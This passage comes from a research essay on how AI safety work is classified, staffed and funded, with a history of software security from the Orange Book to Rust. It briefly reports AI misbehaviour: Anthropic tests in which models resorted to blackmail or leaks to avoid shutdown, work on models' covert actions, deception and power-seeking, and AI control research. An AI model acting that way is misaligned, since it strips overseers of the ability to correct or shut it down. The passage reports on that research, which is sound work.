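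Experienced people are especially hard to track this way. In late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described their needs in 23 interviews. Technical organizations had many promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. AI companies moved existing engineers into many of the jobs that put safety research into practice. These engineers must make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and they need to know the company's systems. For governance jobs, the most important gap was experience inside government, though this finding is weaker because there were fewer governance interviews.

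These interviews also help answer a question left open in the discussion of grants, whether funding a category will produce people to do the work. In technical research, funding may attract junior researchers faster than anyone can train them. In policy, a grant can pay for a placement in a government office, but gaining the experience still takes time.

### The companies' own job pages

AI companies advertise many jobs outside the scope of a safety job board. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the companies' own job pages in early March 2026 and found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. On the 80,000 Hours board, 39.1% of Anthropic's postings had the research tag. The two Anthropic figures cover different periods and define research differently, but most of the gap probably comes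 from how the board selects jobs.

Sales and related work was the largest category of open roles at both companies. Its share had grown in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, so a company can hire many more engineers without hiring any for safety. Three of Anthropic's openings were for lawyers to negotiate data center contracts, which is not safety work, so a study that simply counted lawyers would overstate how many work on AI safety.

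Research's falling share of job openings doesn't show that either company was hiring fewer researchers, because the total number of openings may have grown. Denain and Hutcheson also sorted jobs by function without a separate category for safety, so they would count a researcher studying deceptive models with all the other researchers.

### Counting the people already in the field

Counts of current staff avoid some of these problems. One estimate from September 2025 put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents and nontechnical work at about 500, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. If that is right, technical staff doubled in three years and nontechnical staff grew fivefold.

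The estimate covers organizations that its compiler could identify as working on AI safety. The compiler found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then judged staff numbers mainly from their websites. Readers raised several objections:

- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, pointed out that many people work on AI safety in organizations that don't describe themselves that way. The list gave that center 10 staff, and the researcher would have said 18.
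- The same researcher thought that many Chinese groups were missing.
- A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said the list counted 25 people there although perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.
- The same person asked why the nontechnical list had included Google DeepMind but not other leading AI companies with governance teams.

The compiler accepted much of this and later added organizations. The lists still contain errors. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, with 10 staff and with 40, which alone could inflate the total by several percent. Epoch AI appears on both lists, with 5 technical and 20 nontechnical staff. The nontechnical list also includes officials at the European AI Office, forecasters, and campaigners at PauseAI, so its total doesn't show how many people work on legal problems and how many on organizational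 ones.

One entry in the lists bears on whether reclassifying a problem brings in different people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The lists show a technical group of 10 ending and an advocacy group of 5 starting. That fits Abbott's theory that a problem needs a different profession when it is diagnosed differently, but the numbers are rough guesses about one small organization.

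### Safety teams that companies closed, moved or created

Companies also reorganize their existing staff. Most known cases come from announcements and news reports, which are more likely to cover the closure of a team than the reassignment of a few engineers.

A technical job title has not reliably protected safety staff from layoffs. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, the company cut its trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse and harmful content, by about 30%. It cut the engineers among them by 80%, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. Engineers may have been easier to lay off because outside contractors did much of the content moderation.

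In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. They could still work on safety there, but they would have less independence from the people trying to launch the product. In 2025, Meta created a new team for "superintelligence alignment and safety", with about five people according to the staff count.

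OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team worked on a technical problem, how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. That October, OpenAI also closed a team that worked on a mainly organizational and policy problem, advising on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI.

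OpenAI continued its technical safety research. It introduced a new safety training method in December 2024, and in September 2025 it reported with Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, that training had reduced models' covert actions about thirtyfold. Companies can use such methods directly in their products, while advice that the company isn't ready is harder to use and may be unwelcome. This difference could explain why some kinds of safety work survive a reorganization better than others. However, the departures at OpenAI also involved disagreements among its leaders, and two teams are too few to support a firm conclusion.

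Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that the company does safety and interpretability research itself because this has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. It gave the same reason for the company's biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. For other work, Anthropic was setting up a separate fund, initially with 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

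By this account, the company chooses what work to do itself by its commercial value, and labeling a problem technical matters only to the extent that technical work has such value. It often does, since a better-understood model is usually a better product. Remedies that restrict the company are less likely to meet that test. The fund could support some of them, such as research on oversight, but Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which help many legal remedies become law.

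## What academics publish on

Academics can choose their topics more freely than company researchers, although they still need money for students and computers. Their publications might therefore show which descriptions of a safety problem attract researchers when no investor or manager chooses for them. Several groups have counted AI safety papers, and their results depend heavily on what they counted as safety.

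### How the search decides the count

Researchers who count publications usually start by choosing where to look, such as a set of conferences. They search titles and abstracts for certain words, and then people or a language model read the matches and assign each paper to a category.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training examples, and the most common kind of work was designing an algorithm and testing it. They concluded that AI safety extends ordinary engineering practice and covers much more than the risk of human extinction.

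That describes the 383 papers fairly, but the search term "robust" probably brought in many of them. Engineers call a method robust if it tolerates bad data, whatever its purpose. Searching for "liability" or "oversight" would have made the field look different. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also rejected papers tied to one area of application, which would tend to exclude a study of how a particular hospital supervises its AI. They suggested that a broader idea of AI safety could bring the field more funding, which is the kind of benefit Gieryn associated with boundary-work.

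*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defined safety more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into safety, ethics (harms to people and groups, such as discrimination), reliability and everything else. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics.

A new method for training image classifiers on mislabeled data could count as safety research in the 2025 review but would count as reliability research in the 2026 study. Silva called the definitions the main design decision, and some of the findings follow from them. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, but a paper mainly about such harms would usually have been classified as ethics. The finding that 94% of safety papers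 rely on automated metrics is more informative, because the definition of safety doesn't require them.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on papers they had labeled by hand, the safety list picked up 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list picked up 56%. They therefore had a language model check the 11,831 papers that passed the search, which left 6,442.

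Roytburg and Miller then labeled each paper by its keywords. They called the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms "pure" safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms "pure" ethics, and the remaining 609 mixed.

The lists put "interpretability" under safety and both "AI governance" and "AI regulation" under ethics. A proposal for enforcing limits on dangerous AI models could therefore count as ethics, even if its author worked at a safety organization. The language model's instructions likewise defined safety as a set of technical challenges. The study can't show that safety researchers neglect law, because it classifies much of the legal work as ethics.

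Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors with the same label. If authors had ignored the labels when choosing collaborators, about half of the links would have done so.

Roytburg and Miller describe these as links between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right. A joint paper by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would have changed at least one of their labels, so the figure for such authors alone would have been 100%. Just over half of the authors in the network had mixed records, and the published percentages are consistent with each other if each of these authors was assigned to the closer side.

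The figure is also somewhat inflated because authors get their labels from the papers they write, including the ones they write together. Two people who have only written papers with each other will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between shared papers and shared labels, so the comparison doesn't correct for the inflation.

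Few people seem to connect safety and ethics researchers, almost entirely because a few prolific people connect most of any academic collaboration network. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, compared with 86.4% in the shuffled networks.

Safety and ethics researchers are modestly separated in the co-author network. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15.0%, so by this measure an ethics researcher was slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. The two groups mostly write separately, but researchers also tend to write with others from their own department, and this study can't distinguish that from an effect of the labels.

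### Shared problems in separate papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the contents of the AI ethics and AI safety literatures. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from the earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

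The ethics and safety papers covered several of the same problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance, but often treated them differently. On governance, the ethics papers were mostly about who is liable or accountable, while the safety papers were more about keeping systems robust and reliable. The same gap in oversight can therefore become a legal problem in one literature and a technical problem in the other, and researchers with different skills will work on it.

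A language model also rated how far each paper engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. The remaining 163 papers criticized the other field, placed its concerns alongside their own or tried to combine the two. The high share of disengaged papers is unsurprising, because most papers on any narrow topic don't discuss a neighboring field. The ratings are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample, their agreement with the model was at first only fair to moderate, and improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

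None of the 59 papers that combined safety and ethics dealt with robustness against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Researchers seem to combine the two fields much more often when they discuss whose values a system should follow than when they engineer it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, although they thought private money, lobbying and politics might be the main causes of open hostility between the fields.

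They also left out work that calls itself sociotechnical AI safety, because the term's meaning was unclear. Dönmez and Falenska's *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) gives some idea of why. It searched 37,260 abstracts on language technology for seven terms, including "sociotechnical", "moral", "value" and "feedback", and kept papers with at least two of them. People then judged which of these papers had a sociotechnical focus, so a paper could be among the final 281 without using the word "sociotechnical".

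The largest group of papers Dönmez and Falenska reviewed, with 75, was about adjusting models to fit people's recorded preferences. Another 66 were about values, morals or culture, 45 about bias and 32 about preventing harmful outputs. The rest covered personalization, use across languages and factual accuracy. No group was about company procedures, regulators or courts. Dönmez and Falenska defined their subject as the social desirability of an AI system's behavior, which is narrower than the sociotechnical approach to safety, and the papers they reviewed came from a single technical community. Even so, a funder looking for research on institutions could search for sociotechnical work and find mostly research on model outputs.

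The most common label for a paper's goal was "underspecified". Many of the papers used words like "values" or "safety" without specifying whose values they referred to or which behavior counted as safe.

### What AI companies publish

The AI companies' own safety teams also publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research of five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It counted 383 company papers on safety and reliability, about 18% of the companies' research on generative AI, and 795 university papers, about 13% of the universities'.

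The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release and left research on bias mostly to academics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses or the companies' own legal liabilities. These similar shares make it harder to blame commercial motives alone for how little research there is on such risks.

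This count also depended on where the researchers looked. The public database they used contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the field's largest publishers, so they collected Anthropic's research from its website.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on technical safety from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability. Only three were about whether models seek power, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

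Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by each topic's effect on a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less offensive and much more helpful, so companies have good reason to study it. Preventing power-seeking might make a model worse at carrying out long plans, which many customers want it to do. On this account, the technical label explains little, because all 80 papers were technical and the companies still strongly preferred some topics to others.

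But the account has already failed once. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become much more interested in building demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise dangerous models. Less than a year later, in June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models in which models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. Companies also leave some research unpublished, especially on defenses that an attacker could study, so their papers are an incomplete record of their work.

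### Papers compared with grants

The dataset behind the $763.6 million grant total also counts preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. Its compiler searched for phrases associated with each topic, then ran a separate search for AI safety as a whole, counting each paper once.

| Preprints | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
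| Training on human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The number of interpretability papers grew more than ninefold in four years, although the dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for the subject. The compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants, based on the field's average ratio of papers to grant money, and concluded that attention to the subject far exceeded its funding.

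AI safety papers as a whole increased almost elevenfold over the same period, slightly faster than interpretability papers, though the comparison is rough because the two searches used different phrases. Whatever drew people to interpretability probably also drew them to the rest of AI safety.

Most of the gap comes from the low grant figure. At the field's average rate, another $37 million or so in interpretability grants would close it. If Open Philanthropy's technical request were split evenly across its research areas, the seven on transparent models would get about $13 million, and counting that would shrink the gap from 37-fold to less than threefold. Investors' money can also fund papers, and counting Goodfire's first funding round would reverse the gap.

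Three other sources of money are missing from the grant figure:

- A company that employs interpretability researchers pays them salaries, and no grant appears however much it spends.
- Nonprofits can do interpretability research with general grants, as FAR.AI does.
- Universities pay professors and doctoral students from teaching income and ordinary computer science grants, which nobody records as spending on AI safety.

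The companies wrote few of the papers. Delaney and colleagues found 19, equal to about 5% of the roughly 350 in the dataset for the same two and a half years. The companies may have contributed much more indirectly. In July 2024, for instance, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for finding recognizable concepts inside its open models. Academics could use it without repeating the expensive computation, and lists of grants don't include its value. Delaney and colleagues also thought interpretability suited universities, because researchers can improve its techniques without using the largest models and can readily publish the results.

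Governance had the opposite gap, with more money than its number of papers would predict. This too is partly a result of the search, which looked for governance papers only in the computers and society section of a preprint website. Legal scholars mostly publish in law reviews, and policy institutes mostly publish their own reports, so the count would miss much of their work. Governance grants also pay for work that produces no papers, such as advising officials.

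### Whether the money comes first

The dataset includes topics on which papers multiplied after grants arrived, as we would expect if funders direct academic attention, and others on which the papers came first, as we would expect if funders follow it.

In governance, funding seems to have come before research. Open Philanthropy made its $55 million grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a survey of the literature, still found "a severe lack of research into concrete policies regarding AI". Governance grants then rose every year until 2023.

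AI control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, is another possible case. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and Redwood set out its research program on control in 2023. But if the funder was backing a promising group that hadn't yet settled on this program, the classification "AI control", which the compiler added afterward, can't have attracted the money.

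For evaluations, the work came before the dedicated funding. Organizations were testing models for dangerous abilities by 2022, some of them surely with general grants, but the dataset shows no grants for evaluations before 2024. It then shows about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. Governments provided most of that money, after early testers had shown that such work was possible.

Research on training with human feedback grew fastest, from 25 papers to 1,777, and the dataset lists no grants for it. The method began as safety research, but once it became a standard way to make chatbots useful, companies and academics had many reasons to study it that were unrelated to safety funding.

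Grants don't consistently come before papers, or papers before grants. Grants seem to matter most for work that has no commercial use and no established place in a university, which describes much of AI governance. Researchers have taken up topics that cost little to study or that improve a product without waiting for a safety funder. Yearly totals can't establish more than this, since a paper can appear a year or two after the grant that paid for it, and several of these topics have only a handful of grants. A funder could learn more by comparing what applicants who narrowly won a grant published afterward with what those who narrowly missed one did.

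### Conferences, careers and benchmarks

Academics also choose topics they can publish on. The three ethics conferences in Silva's study accepted 1,708 papers in six years, while NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted 5,286 in 2025. A computer scientist whose safety project leads to a new training method can submit it to any of several huge conferences every year, but a colleague who studies how companies respond to warnings from their own safety staff has far fewer places to publish, most of them outside computer science.

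Hiring and promotion committees usually look for publications in their own field's leading venues, so a young computer scientist takes a risk by writing for a law review. Some safety researchers, however, don't regard universities as the main source of good work. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected the AI safety community of "some prejudice" against traditional academia. A safety report on an organization's website may be widely read in that community but do little for its author's academic career.

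Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, also favor technical work. A doctoral student can run a new method on an existing benchmark in a few weeks and report that it beat the previous best score, and reviewers can judge the claim quickly. This may be why 94% of the safety papers in Silva's study used automated metrics. No comparable test exists for whether a company's board oversees its engineers properly. To study this, a researcher would have to gain the company's trust, interview people for months and defend conclusions drawn from a single case.

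These pressures would favor technical papers even if every funder were neutral. They also make the effect of a label hard to isolate, because problems labeled technical tend to be the ones with benchmarks and large conferences. Interpretability has both, and its papers multiplied with little dedicated grant money.

Academics lack the data to answer some questions, whether they classify them as technical, organizational or legal. To study how chatbots affect users, they need records of real conversations and failures, and AI companies hold nearly all of these. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outsiders access, but point out that the records could expose a company to lawsuits. They think the law would probably have to change first to protect companies from some of that liability.

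## The history of software security

Most of the data on AI safety grants, jobs and papers come from the past decade, a short period for observing how researchers change their views of a field's central problem. Software security is about forty years older, and its leading figures have changed their views several times, looking for remedies in mathematical proof, emergency response, easier passwords, economic incentives, company management and safer programming languages. Historians have recorded who proposed most of these changes and, less completely, who paid for them.

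### The military wants a proof

Until the 1960s a military computer usually ran one job at a time, and an agency could protect secret data by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, so a user without a security clearance might share a machine with someone reading secret files. Most of the Air Force airlift command's flights were unclassified, but it occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted to handle both on the same computers.

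In 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation. Its classified 1970 report covered organizational as well as technical matters, but its main message was that no existing technology could protect secret files on a machine open to users without security clearance. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate in computer science, thought that Ware's group had listed problems and offered almost no solutions (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

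Schell commissioned a second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, which reported in October 1972. Its members estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it couldn't safely let users with different clearances share a computer, and they proposed an $8 million research program. The program centered on Schell's own idea of a security kernel, a small core that would contain all the code that enforces security and check every request for data. If engineers could analyze and test that core completely, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system would not let a user read forbidden files.

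Some of the funding came before the official descriptions that seem to have attracted it, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was already paying for a prototype secure operating system while Ware's task force was meeting. Schell's office started several projects before Anderson's panel had reported, and Schell convened the panel partly because his commanding officer wanted expert support for the work. The panel therefore gave an official description to research that its sponsor had already chosen.

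The description also failed to secure lasting funding. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and in 1976 the funding collapsed, although nobody had refuted Anderson's panel. ARPA then began funding the work, and by the late 1970s it was paying for at least four secure operating systems. Steve Walker, who ran that program, then moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense and promoted a cheaper approach for the government. Computer manufacturers would build secure products to sell to anyone, and a government center would grade them.

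Walker proposed housing the center in the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been slow to work openly on computer security, but it did not want to lose the subject to civilians. Walker recalled that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded on the desk and threatened to go to the President. But Inman had already worked out a compromise with Walker's boss, and the center opened inside the NSA in 1981. The two sides agreed on the technical description throughout and fought over what Gusfield called problem ownership.

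The center published its grading criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the color of the cover. The counts below come from Lipner's record of completed evaluations and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users can control who sees their files | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels files by secrecy and enforces rules that users can't override | 28 |
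| B2 and B3 | The whole design follows an explicit model of security | 11 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof connects the design to the model | 4 |

Only four of the 76 evaluations reached the top grade, A1, and even for those, the proof covered the system's written specification, not the program itself. The center had expected to add a higher grade for proofs of code, but such proofs were too slow. On one early project, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work. At that rate, verifying the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1, would have taken 7 to 20 person-years.

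Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a correct design gives little assurance about a program that departs from it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that proofs of code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong and that finding flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit.

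The bigger obstacle was that few customers wanted A1 systems. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it redesigned the product, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 version would have a market at most 5% larger than a B3 version would, so Honeywell stopped the formal work. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a secure kernel in 1981 and tested it with customers in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive, and much of the market had moved from shared machines to workstations. DEC canceled the kernel in 1990. Export controls would have blocked many foreign sales, and government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement.

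Lipner has a personal stake in this explanation because he was the DEC manager who canceled the kernel for lack of a market. Some colleagues thought there were enough buyers. But SCOMP's sales also support his explanation, as does IBM's decision to give away a B2 operating system instead of continuing to market it.

The Orange Book also described the problem too narrowly. Schaefer, who had helped develop its grades, pointed out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that they applied to standalone computers. Customers, however, were connecting their computers to networks. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that familiarity with the Orange Book was uneven among manufacturers, auditors and users, partly because its vocabulary was so different from theirs.

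A purchasing rule got more products evaluated than proof did. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use systems with at least the modest C2 grade. Evaluations rose from 3 in 1989 to 17 in 1994. But in the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and the evaluated ones fared no better than the rest. The government had created a demand for certificates, and vendors met it partly by writing evaluators design documents that the vendors' own developers didn't use.

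### The worm and the response teams

On November 2, 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. He had meant it as a harmless experiment, but it overloaded thousands of computers and disrupted the network. University researchers stopped it within days, largely by calling and emailing people they knew.

Thirty-four days after the worm appeared, DARPA, as ARPA was then called, announced a new center to coordinate responses. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how informal the arrangement was. DARPA and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University made a handshake agreement, and the center took its first call on the night of the announcement. After a week it had four part-time staff, some of whom had never worked on computer security. Mark Zajicek, whose degree was in electrical engineering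 and bioengineering, answered the phone, took notes and passed them to someone with the right technical knowledge. The manager's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too. She joined the team and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

This was a much more organizational view of security. The center encouraged software vendors to fix flaws, but it mostly worked to get warnings to the right people. A handbook from the late 1990s called technical experience desirable in new staff but gave far more weight to "willingness and ability to follow procedures" and a professional manner with the public. These priorities seem sensible given the Equifax breach, where a correct warning went out to an outdated mailing list.

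DARPA had funded security kernels a decade earlier, and the response staff were largely separate from the researchers who designed secure systems. This is therefore one of the better cases for Abbott's theory that a new diagnosis brings in different workers. But it isn't clear that DARPA reclassified the problem first and then looked for people to match. It had an emergency and a research center it could call on, and it was obvious that someone had to answer the phone.

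In 1992, hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. The universities' computer staff concluded that they needed a permanent response team. The Australian government rejected their application for funding late that year, but they started the team in March 1993 with very little money. They also had a financial motive, since NASA subsidized Australia's network connection and might have stopped if the attacks continued.

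Once such teams existed, companies began to pay for them. Eleven teams formed an international group in 1990, and by September 1996 it had 59 members, 23 of them commercial. Slayton and Clarke argue that the teams' work will never end, because large systems always contain hidden flaws and vendors have little reason to spend heavily on removing them when buyers can't judge security. Nobody knows how many attacks the teams prevented, and Slayton and Clarke's history draws on interviews with 17 early leaders of the field, who presumably think the work was worthwhile.

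### Users and incentives

Security departments in the 1990s often blamed careless users. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 employees at two organizations about their passwords. Employees who had to keep changing many passwords wrote them down or used a series of similar ones. Security staff believed people should know only what they needed to, so they told employees little about real threats, and employees formed their own ideas of what was dangerous. Adams and Sasse concluded that many users broke the rules because the rules didn't fit their work.

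*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program that most people thought had a good interface. Twelve participants each played a political campaign volunteer who had to send secret plans to colleagues. After 90 minutes, only a third had signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three had sent the secret unencrypted while believing they had protected it. Seven had encrypted messages with their own public key, so their colleagues could not read them.

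With only twelve participants, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Even the higher figure would be poor for people who had an hour and a half and knew they were testing a security program. Whitten and Tygar argued that security software needs stricter usability standards than other software. People open an email program to send email, not to manage keys, and they can't take back a secret they have exposed.

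Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shifted the discussion from users to those who profit from insecurity. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), he compared disputes over cash machine withdrawals in the United States and Britain. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while British customers usually had to prove the bank wrong, and British banks became careless and suffered more fraud. A software company also has good reason to sell an insecure product now and repair it later, because the first to reach the market can attract so many users that rivals never catch up. Anderson also criticized evaluation schemes in which the vendor pays the evaluator, because the vendor can choose a lenient one.

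The Workshop on the Economics of Information Security first met at Berkeley in 2002, and its early papers included Varian's model of best and weakest efforts. Carnegie Mellon held the first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security in 2005. The two conferences gave researchers somewhere to publish, but neither was a large source of money.

Dedicated funding took longer. In 2012, 13 years after *Users Are Not the Enemy*, the British government, with the intelligence agency GCHQ among the funders, put £3.8 million into a research institute on the science of cybersecurity and made Sasse its director. By 2013, NSF had a separate track for social and economic research in its cybersecurity program. Usable security researchers had described the problem this way well before most of the money arrived, so it is hard to argue that they did so to suit a funder.

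The first studies had sponsors, however. BT, the British telephone company, helped pay for Adams's doctorate and had a practical interest in the work because its help desk spent a great deal resetting forgotten passwords. The US Postal Service supported Whitten and Tygar. Organizations that were losing money on a problem, or expected to, seem to have paid for research before the science agencies created a category for it.

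Practical results also came slowly. The US standards agency did not advise against forcing people to change passwords on a schedule until 2017. For encryption, engineers provided the most effective remedy. By April 2016, WhatsApp had turned on encryption for about a billion people, who didn't have to choose keys or know that keys existed. Whitten and Tygar had described a usability problem, and programmers largely solved it by removing the need for users to do anything, much as Weinberg would have recommended.

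### Companies change how they work

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. The consulting firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to consider other suppliers. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose security when they had to decide between adding features and fixing security problems.

Microsoft stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 employees took security training and searched their code for flaws. This cost roughly $100 million. In 2004 the company made a set of security procedures compulsory for most of its products. Developers had to consider likely attacks during design, and a security team reviewed each product before release. Lipner, who had canceled DEC's kernel 14 years earlier, helped run this program.

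The remedy was mostly organizational because it gave security staff more say over when a product was ready, though the daily work was programming. Windows Server 2003 needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 had over a comparable period. But the count depends on how hard outsiders looked for flaws, and the review had missed some serious ones. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003.

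The threat of losing customers clearly preceded both Microsoft's reclassification of the security problem and the funding to address it. Asking which of those two came first is less useful here, because when a chief software architect with Gates's authority reclassifies a problem, funding comes with the new classification. Researchers had complained about Windows for years without bringing about either change.

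Customers also tried to redefine the problem. In 2003 the security heads of several large corporations founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against relying on the perimeter, the firewalls that separate a company's internal network from the internet. For *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, Spencer and Pizio (2023) studied the forum's archives and interviewed four of its founders. The founders thought firewalls had become porous as business moved online, and that companies should protect the data itself. The forum closed in 2013, but its argument helped lead to "zero trust" systems, which check every request, including those from inside the network.

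The Jericho Forum changed how the problem was described but still treated it as technical, so a count of technical and nontechnical projects would not show this change. Its members had influence because they bought a lot of security products, but Spencer and Pizio studied changes in meaning and did not track spending. They also note that a US military project was developing similar ideas at the same time, so some of the change might have happened without the forum.

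On April 7, 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. The immediate cause was a missing check on the length of a request, which programmers could fix in a few lines of code. But many people asked instead how such important software could have only one full-time developer and receive about $2,000 a year in donations.

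Seventeen days after the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in April 2014, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced that 13 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, would each give at least $100,000 a year for three years. The total of at least $3.9 million was small for companies of that size, but it paid for full-time work on OpenSSL and helped other neglected projects. OpenSSL had been short of resources for years, and anyone could have described the shortage as an organizational problem before the flaw was disclosed. That description seems to have attracted money only after the flaw gave the companies an urgent reason to worry.

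The money did not solve the general problem. A fund for the most important projects leaves out those that nobody has recognized as important. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing files. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the trust of its sole maintainer, who worked unpaid and had written publicly about being overstretched.

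### Engineers return to the code

Heartbleed was a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. James Anderson's panel described one as early as 1972, and the 1988 worm exploited another. Programmers can easily make these errors in C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems are written. Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program runs. It began as one programmer's personal project and later had the support of the browser developer Mozilla.

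Google adopted Rust for new parts of Android, its phone operating system, and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities per year also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that there are about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

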